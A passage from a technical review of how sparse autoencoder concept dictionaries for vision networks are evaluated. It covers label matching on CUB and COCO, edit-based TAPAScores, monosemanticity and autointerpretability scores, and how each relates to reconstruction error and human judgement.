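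| COCO, Matryoshka | Falls | Rises, then levels off | Rises to 2,048, then levels off |

On COCO, the largest TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries, with 4,096 concepts, have the lowest reconstruction loss, but dictionaries of about 500 to 1,000 concepts have better TAPAScores. Concepts in the largest dictionaries therefore respond less reliably when an object disappears.

On CUB, reconstruction loss was a better guide for BatchTopK and Matryoshka, because a large dictionary did badly on all three measures. Klotz and colleagues attribute the rising loss to overfitting. CUB has 5,994 training photographs, so with one activation per photograph, a dictionary of 4,096 concepts averages about 1.5 activations per concept. The loss could still mislead, because if it rises over the whole range of sizes, it is lowest for the smallest dictionary, with 128 concepts, whereas the matching scores peak at 512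 and 256.

Across all the SAEs, the matching score and TAPAScore were positively correlated on CUB, but they diverged for TopK. A possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that a large dictionary has room for concepts that respond to a single species. Such a concept would match that species' attributes, but painting stripes on another bird would not activate it. A good match with the labels therefore needs confirming with an edit test. On COCO, the correlation was close to zero for groups of concepts and negative for single concepts.

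The decline in TAPAScore was smaller with DINOv2. On COCO, it was mild and appeared only in the largest dictionaries. On CUB, the Matryoshka SAE had its best TAPAScores at the largest dictionary sizes, where its reconstruction loss was apparently also highest. So lower loss can accompany better or worse scores, depending on the network, the dataset and the type of SAE.

Matching scores also depend on how many concepts are active per photograph. With a TopK dictionary of 1,024 concepts on CLIP, scores on CUB were highest with 16 or 32 active concepts and fell sharply with 64 or 128. Allowing more active concepts normally reduces the reconstruction error, so this is another case where a lower error can accompany worse matching scores.

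These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reconstruction, because changing the dictionary's size also changes how finely it divides the data. If a large dictionary splits "striped belly" into ten kinds of stripe, a group of three concepts will miss many striped bellies, even if people would find each kind clear. A falling TAPAScore can therefore mean only that the concepts are narrower than the labels, not that they are harder to understand.

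### Concepts without labels

A concept that responds to conifers could be obvious to any viewer, but CUB has no label for conifers. Under Network Dissection, such a concept would count as uninterpretable. Klotz and colleagues' matching score would leave it out, so it would not raise the dictionary's score.

Meaningless concepts also do not affect the matching score. Each of the 312 attributes is matched to at most three concepts, so at most 936 concepts can contribute to the score. In a dictionary of 4,096, at least 3,160 concepts could be meaningless without changing it. The score measures how well the dictionary covers the labelled attributes, not the share of its concepts that people can understand.

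*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) instead starts from a concept and looks up the attributes that its top images share. One concept's top images all showed birds with a white throat and black eyes. This approach can expose meaningless concepts, but an evaluator needs to check how common the shared attributes are overall. Black eyes are common among birds, so finding them in a few top images is weak evidence that the concept is meaningful.

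A low match can also occur because the network's activations contain no information about an attribute, such as leg colour, in which case no dictionary can recover it. To separate this from a failure of the dictionary, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) trains a linear probe on the original activations and divides the best concept's F1 by the probe's F1. If the concept scores 0.3 and the probe 0.4, the concept has reached 75% of the probe's F1. The study also compares concepts with labelled regions patch by patch, so a concept must be active in the right place to match.

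Klotz and colleagues plot a similar probe as an upper bound, and all their SAEs on CLIP's activations for CUB fall well below it. The network therefore contains information about these attributes that small groups of concepts do not recover.

### Noisy labels and imperfect edits

Labelling errors lower the scores of good concepts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 birds have a striped belly, but the annotators missed 20 of them and wrongly labelled 20 others as striped. The labels are right for 96% of the birds, but a concept that is active for exactly the 100 striped birds has an F1 of only 0.80.

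Koh and colleagues note that annotators may disagree about words, with one calling a belly red and another calling it rufous, a reddish brown. In Klotz and colleagues' examples, the concepts matched to "orange upperparts" retrieved four orange birds, but three lacked the label because the orange was on their underparts. The concepts had evidently captured the colour without its location. For "sports ball" on COCO, the top images for the matched concept were all about tennis, but one showed no ball.

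The edits add errors of their own. A classifier flagged about 1,650 of the 3,063 pairs generated for synCUB as doubtful, and the researchers inspected these and removed 130. They accepted the unflagged pairs without inspection. In a later blind review, they rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged pairs, so they put the remaining error rate at roughly 10%. But they also rejected 20.7% of a sample of flagged pairs, compared with 8% in the original inspection. By the standard of the blind review, at least 12% of the final pairs are probably faulty. The synCOCO pairs are more reliable, because someone inspected every pair in the final dataset.

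Even a successful edit can affect concepts that should stay the same. The matched groups for 21% of the untouched attributes switched on or off on synCUB, about 65 attributes per edit, and 12% did on synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues describe these changes as low and conclude that they can't explain the high TAPAScores. Random switching would tend to cancel out in TAPAScore, which averages changes in both directions. But 65 unintended switches make it hard to claim that an edit isolates one attribute for the SAE, whether the generator or the concepts cause them.

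Blurring the part that an attribute describes, using CUB's annotated part positions, is a simpler edit because it needs no image generator, but it can only remove an attribute. Saralajew and colleagues tested it on two models trained to predict named attributes. In a model that computes each attribute score from a small patch of the photograph, blurring the right part lowered the score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, far more than blurring a random area did. In a concept embedding model, a more flexible kind of concept bottleneck, the score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the effect of a random blur.

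### How good a yardstick is CUB?

Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well classifiers could identify the species in each CUB photograph from its attribute labels alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so the labels are informative, but common concept bottleneck models exceed 70% accuracy, and the bird classifier in the ICE study reached 84%.

The bird classifier must therefore rely on information that the labels for a single photograph don't contain. A faithful dictionary needs concepts for that information, and no label will match them. A dictionary that reproduced every label could still omit much of what the network uses. A high matching score on CUB is good evidence that the dictionary contains the labelled attributes, but a low score is weak evidence that people couldn't understand its concepts.

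Saralajew and colleagues call the 37.5% the centre of a reference band, and it is not a ceiling. They used the 112 attributes selected by Koh and colleagues, whereas Klotz and colleagues matched all 312, and the full set might identify more species. Much of the shortfall also comes from errors and omissions in the labels for individual photographs. The majority-vote labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, are enough to identify the species.

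Dropping the labels that annotators were unsure about raises agreement between the labels for single photographs and the majority vote only from about 82% to 84%, and removes about 45% of the labels. The classifiers also do worse, and the best type reaches 25.3% in the published results.

With majority-vote labels, a concept that recognised the species from its head would also match the labels for its wings and tail. Saralajew and colleagues saw this happen in their patch-based model. When they trained it on majority-vote labels, the score for a body attribute peaked near the right part only 18% of the time, compared with 46% when they used the labels for each photograph. The original labels are therefore better for matching concepts, despite their noise.

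Ramaswamy and colleagues found another reason to expect low scores. They trained linear classifiers to predict CUB's attributes from the activations of an ImageNet network, and the median average precision was 2.3%, compared with 65.9% for species. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks photographs with the label above those without it, and the researchers adjusted it as if every attribute and species were equally common. If a supervised classifier can barely detect an attribute in the activations, an unsupervised dictionary's failure to find it is weak evidence against the dictionary.

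### The choice of labelled dataset

The choice of labelled photographs can change the explanation of the same network. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied Network Dissection to a ResNet18 that classifies scenes, separately using two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Of the 123 units they labelled with both datasets, 60 received very different labels. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A unit can respond to two things, but this probably does not explain most of the differences, because the label from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 threshold on the other.

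The same happened when they explained the network's answers as weighted sums of labelled concepts. With ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. The researchers also trained a direction in activation space for each of 32 concepts, once on each dataset. Both directions usually detected the concept well, but they were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. A concept's direction can therefore depend more on the labelled images used to train it than on the concept's name.

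Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data. Testing on several datasets also helps. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi and colleagues score vision dictionaries on six datasets, which cover objects, scenes, food, textures and facial expressions. Their evaluation follows the strategy of an earlier study, ConceptScope. For each category, they select the best concept using 50 training images and score it on separate images, so a chance match in the first set doesn't inflate the result.

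F1 scores from different datasets still can't be compared directly, because F1 depends on how common the label is. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Suppose a concept is active in 80% of images with a dog and 2% of images without one. In 10,000 Pascal images it would have 960 hits and 176 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.82. In 10,000 ADE20k images it would have 40 hits and 199 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.28, even though it detects dogs equally well in both datasets. To compare the scores fairly, the evaluator can recalculate them for the same frequency of dogs, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did when they compared attributes with species.

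## Automatic scores that stand in for human judges

Automatic scores use another model in place of human judges, so they don't need participants or attribute labels. The monosemanticity score uses an image network to measure how similar a concept's images are. The autointerpretability score uses a language model to describe the concept and predict where it will be active. An evaluator can run either score on thousands of concepts, but has to know how closely it matches human judgement.

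### The monosemanticity score

A concept is monosemantic if it responds to one thing, such as koalas, and not to several unrelated things. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, start by rescaling a concept's codes over a large set of images to run from 0 to 1. For images *i* and *j*, the weight wᵢⱼ is the product of their two rescaled codes. The similarity sᵢⱼ is the cosine between their embeddings in a separate network, usually DINOv2. The score is a weighted average over all pairs of different images:

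MS = Σ wᵢⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ

Pairs that both activate the concept strongly count the most, and pairs in which either code is zero don't count at all.

The formula in the 2025 preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which penalises rare concepts. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 photographs, a koala concept has a rescaled code of 1 for the 50 koala photographs and 0 for the rest, and the koala photographs have an average similarity to one another of 0.8. A second concept has a code of about 0.5 for nearly every photograph, and random photographs have a similarity of 0.1.

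| | Divided by the weights | Divided by all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Koala concept | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| Concept active everywhere | 0.1 | 0.025 |

Dividing by all pairs gives the meaningless concept a far better score. The preprint's results probably came from the other formula, because they include scores of 1.00, which the preprint's printed formula could not produce, and because the same figures appear in the final paper. But anyone who implements the printed formula will get very different scores.

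Even the corrected formula tends to give low scores to a network's own channels. Their values can be negative, so rescaling puts a typical value near the middle of the range, and almost every photograph gets a substantial weight. If a channel has a rescaled value of 1 for the 50 koalas and 0.5 for the other 950 photographs, pairs of koalas carry less than 1% of the total weight. The channel would score close to the average for random pairs, even though its top images all show koalas. Pach and colleagues report that CLIP's channels score 0.01 and the best SAE concepts score between 0.57 and 1.00, but some of that gap comes from the rescaling.

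The best concept's score is also a poor summary of a dictionary. A concept that responds to only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain one. In the preprint's appendix, the best score for one type of SAE on CLIP's last layer rose from 0.89 to 1.00 when the dictionary grew from four to 64 times the number of channels, but the average fell from 0.23 to 0.13.

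### Agreement with people

To validate the score, Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of 16 images, each set containing the images that most strongly activated one concept or channel. The question was which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. They collected answers for 1,000 pairs from 71 people on Mechanical Turk, with three answers per pair, and took the majority vote. People chose the set with the higher score 82.8% of the time. (The preprint's main text gives 79.0%, but the figures in its appendix average about 82%.)

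The 82.8% agreement rate applies when differences between two concepts' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. Agreement was 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. Real concepts usually have closer scores than an even spread implies. In one of the SAEs used for the study, scores had a standard deviation of 0.19, so if they were roughly normally distributed, two random concepts would differ by about 0.2 on average. With that distribution and the published agreement rates, the expected agreement is about 70%. The score is therefore good at separating very coherent concepts from very incoherent ones, but much less reliable for ranking typical concepts.

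The question also matched what the score measures, because people judged whether the images were alike. Unlike Colin and colleagues' participants, they didn't have to name the concept or find it in a new photograph. The embeddings describe whole images, so a concept for stripes that responded to zebras, flags and deckchairs would probably get a low score, even though most people could name it. The score also barely differs between trained and untrained SAEs, as Klotz and colleagues found.

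### The choice of judging network

The score depends heavily on which network supplies the embeddings. CLIP's channels average 0.01 with embeddings from DINOv2 and 0.48 with embeddings from a smaller CLIP model, according to the preprint. The averages differ because CLIP gives even unrelated photographs fairly similar embeddings.

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured this effect on a small version of ImageNet. The average similarity between images was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and 0.52 for CLIP. Monosemanticity scores followed the same order, whichever network the SAE was used to explain.

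One remedy is to apply the correction for guessing from the forced-choice task, using the average for the original channels as the baseline. The SAE whose concepts average 0.23 with DINOv2 averages 0.62 with CLIP. After the correction, these averages become 0.22 and 0.27, so most of the apparent difference disappears.

Filus and Pokuciński instead propose a score that needs no second network. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score treats each image as the set of SAE concepts active in it. For two images that activate the concept under test, the similarity is

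concepts active in both / concepts active in at least one

The score is the average over up to 1,000 such pairs. It mostly agreed with the monosemanticity score when DINOv3 was the judge, with rank correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. For CLIP, the correlations varied more.

This score has a different weakness, because the SAE supplies both the concept and the evidence for it. Suppose two bird photographs each have ten active concepts and share only "bird". Their similarity is 1/19, or 0.05. If the SAE splits "bird" into five near-copies that are always active together, and each photograph still has ten active concepts, the similarity rises to 5/15, or 0.33. The more redundant dictionary gets a score six times higher for the same photographs. None of the paper's five experiments compares the new score with human answers, so it is unclear whether the new score matches human judgement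 better than the one it is meant to replace.

### Same reconstruction, different scores

Both monosemanticity and reconstruction error depend on how many concepts an SAE may use for each image. Pach and colleagues found that R² rose from 31.3% with one active concept to 74.9% with 50, while monosemanticity generally fell. They chose 20, which gave an R² of 66.8%.

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, show that this trade-off is not the whole story. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 concepts on three networks and added one of two penalties. The first shrinks the codes that are too small to make the top *k*, which discourages a concept from responding weakly to many images. The second concentrates each image's code in fewer concepts. These are the average results over three runs for a vision transformer on ImageNet:

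| Active concepts | | No penalty | First penalty | Second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | R² | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.800 |
| | Monosemanticity | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| 64 | R² | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.824 |
| | Monosemanticity | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 |
| 128 | R² | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.843 |
| | Monosemanticity | 0.155 | 0.193 | 0.164 |

Allowing more active concepts improves reconstruction but lowers monosemanticity. With 32 active concepts, however, the first penalty raises monosemanticity by more than a third and leaves R² almost unchanged, and the second penalty improves both measures. An evaluator who looked only at R² would see no reason to use the first penalty.

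Only the penalty differs within each row. The R² values are nearly equal partly because Jacquier and colleagues used separate validation images to choose the strength of each penalty, aiming to raise monosemanticity as far as possible without harming reconstruction.

They also checked the result with ImageNet's class labels. Among the images that activate a concept, the share from that concept's most common class rose from 24% to 38% with the first penalty and 32 active concepts. Gains were much smaller for SigLIP2, where monosemanticity rose from 0.586 to 0.594. Class labels have the same bias as whole-image embeddings, since a concept for stripes would score badly here too. The experiment therefore shows that SAEs with the same R² can differ in how coherent their concepts are, but not that people would understand one set better.

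### The autointerpretability score

The autointerpretability score tests whether a description of a concept predicts its activations on new images. Researchers first developed it for language models, where a concept responds to words and a second language model can read the same text. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images in September 2026 by converting the images to text:

1. They divide each photograph into a 4 by 4 grid, and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, writes a short caption for each of the 16 cells.
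2. For one concept, they select the ten photographs with the highest average activation. Gemma, a language model, receives the captions from five of them, with the concept's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes one sentence describing what the cells with high activations have in common.
3. Gemma then receives that sentence and the captions from ten other photographs, without the activations. Five are the remaining top photographs and five are random. It predicts the activation in each of the 160 cells.
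4. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations.

With *p* for a prediction, *t* for a true activation and bars for their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(p − p̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²)

The correlation is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predictions unrelated to the true values. It doesn't depend on scale, so predictions that are all double the true values still score 1.

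A description can also get a fairly high score without locating the concept. Suppose two photographs have two cells each, and the true activations are 8 and 0 in the first and 0 and 0 in the second. A model that recognises the right photograph but not the right cell might predict 5 and 5 for the first and 0 and 0 for the second, which gives a correlation of 0.58. Reporting a second correlation for only the top photographs would show how much of the score reflects location.

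Other systems generate descriptions without testing them in this way. Chiaburu and colleagues mention MILAN, a 2022 method that searches for a phrase closely associated with the regions where a unit is active, and CLIP-Dissect, a 2023 method that picks a description from a list the user supplies. The prediction step gives the autointerpretability score an advantage, because a vague description such as "parts of a bird" would do badly on CUB, where every photograph has a bird.

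The score also depends on the captions and the language model. For the same SAE, the average ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 across six versions of Gemma, so researchers should compare scores only when they come from the same language model. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the cells, the average fell to −0.01, which confirms that the captions carry information about the concepts. It doesn't show that they carry enough. For example, a caption that mentions "brown and white feathers" may leave out the wing bar that activates the concept.

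### The survey of 16 people

Chiaburu and colleagues checked the score with a survey. People saw five photographs with a concept's activations marked, described the concept, and then predicted its activations in ten new photographs on a scale from 0 to 2. The researchers kept 16 of the 21 participants.

Over 14 photographs, the scores of Gemma and the participants had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The true correlation could therefore be strong or close to zero. (The other six photographs had no activation anywhere, so no correlation could be calculated for them.)

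The survey covered only two concepts, tree branches and water, and both were easy to recognise. Photographs that were hard for Gemma also tended to be hard for people. But two concepts are too few to test whether the score ranks concepts as people would, because they would be in the right order half the time by chance. The researchers also excluded people who gave vague or missing descriptions of both concepts. Some of these people may not have tried, but others may have found the concepts unclear, which is what the survey was meant to detect.

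Participants averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, while Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88. A language model may therefore predict a concept's activations better than the people the explanation is meant for. The human averages also give a rough idea of a good score. Most participants identified both concepts, but their predictions were still far from perfect, so 1 is not a realistic target.

### Twenty-seven dictionaries

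The main experiment combined three types of SAE, three networks and three datasets: CUB, Caltech 101 and ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The SAE types were TopK, vanilla (the basic version, with a penalty on the codes) and MP-SAE. MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, which adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that best fits what is still missing from the reconstruction. In the table, AIS is the average autointerpretability score.

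| Network and dataset | Vanilla R² | Vanilla AIS | TopK R² | TopK AIS | MP-SAE R² | MP-SAE AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet100 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| DINOv2, Caltech 101 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| ViT, CUB | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| ViT, ImageNet100 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
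| ViT, Caltech 101 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| SigLIP, CUB | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| SigLIP, ImageNet100 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| SigLIP, Caltech 101 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

R² runs from 0.89 to 0.99 and AIS from 0.02 to 0.43, and SAEs with similar R² can have very different AIS. The TopK SAE for ViT on CUB has an R² of 0.952 and an AIS of 0.023, while the MP-SAE for DINOv2 on ImageNet100 has an R² of 0.979 and an AIS of 0.433. These two differ in SAE type, model and dataset, but AIS also varies widely when only the SAE type changes. For ViT on ImageNet100, the MP-SAE reconstructs slightly worse than the TopK SAE but has an AIS about eight times as high.

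These averages describe a small part of each dictionary. Chiaburu and colleagues scored the 200 concepts with the highest average activation out of 12,288, after removing rarely active ones. They also averaged the activations within each grid cell, so a concept for something as small as an eye has little chance of being selected. The results therefore apply more to widespread concepts such as water and vegetation.

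The TopK SAE on ViT and CUB had the lowest average correlation, 0.02, but some of its concepts probably had strong correlations, since 43% of them had a correlation significantly different from zero (p < 0.05). Many of the significant correlations were probably negative, meaning that the description predicted activity in the wrong cells. This could happen if Gemma described the bird when the concept responded to the background.

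### Scores that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues also calculated the monosemanticity score and several measures of the dictionary and its codes. They counted a correlation beyond ±0.6 as strong. Only three measures correlated strongly with one another: the share of active codes, the distance from concepts to real activations, and the similarity of the two most alike concepts. The two interpretability scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure.

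The threshold is strict, since with 27 independent dictionaries a correlation of 0.4 would be statistically significant. More importantly, the paper's formula for the monosemanticity score divides by all pairs of images, as the preprint's did. This could explain why the scores are so low, from 0.0004 to 0.106. It could also explain why, in all nine settings, the vanilla SAE, which has the most active codes, scores highest and the MP-SAE, which has the fewest, scores lowest. The scores therefore can't be compared directly with Pach and colleagues' much higher ones, and their lack of correlation with AIS isn't evidence against the corrected score.

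The same problem affects another test on DINOv2 and CUB, where the network's own channels had higher monosemanticity than the SAE's concepts at all four layers tested. Dividing by all pairs favours channels because they are active in nearly every photograph. The SAE had a higher AIS, but at the last layer its lead was only 0.35 to 0.28. Using the channels as the dictionary gives zero reconstruction error, and here their AIS was also higher than that of any of the nine TopK SAEs.

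### High reconstruction, low interpretability?

The table is evidence that R² is a poor guide to AIS, but not that there is a trade-off between them. Across the 27 dictionaries, the two have a weak positive correlation of about 0.2, whereas a trade-off would make it negative. Within each type of SAE, the correlation is about 0.6 for vanilla, 0.5 for TopK and −0.2 for MP-SAE, with only nine dictionaries in each group. Chiaburu and colleagues nevertheless summarise the table as "high reconstruction, low interpretability" and describe it as confirming a known trade-off.

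For two of the three types, a high R² was also easy to reach. The TopK SAEs kept 20% of their codes active, or about 2,458. That is more than three times the number of independent directions needed to rebuild these activations exactly (384 for DINOv2 and 768 for the other networks). The vanilla SAEs had about 6,150 active codes. Pach and colleagues allowed only 20 active concepts, and Colin and colleagues 38. The low AIS of these TopK SAEs is therefore weak evidence about TopK SAEs as researchers normally use them. The number of active codes can't be the only reason for the low AIS, though, because the vanilla SAEs had more active codes and a higher AIS.

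The MP-SAEs are a better test, since they use at most 100 concepts per patch. Their R² is still between 0.89 and 0.99, and their AIS is between 0.28 and 0.43. The MP-SAE for ViT on ImageNet100 has the lowest R² of all 27 dictionaries and the second-highest AIS. So reconstruction does not predict AIS for sparser codes either.

It is harder to establish whether their interpretability is "low". Participants in the survey averaged only 0.51 and 0.63 on two of the clearest concepts, even with an easier scale, and captions that omit visual detail can lower a good concept's score. Concepts that average 0.43 may therefore include many that people would recognise.

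Even 100 active concepts may make reconstruction fairly easy. Among 12,288 random directions, the best match for a random activation of 384 numbers captures about 4% of its squared length. If each of 100 steps captured only 2% of the squared length that remained, together they would capture 87%. Scoring an untrained MP-SAE for both R² and AIS would show how much of either result comes from learning the concepts.
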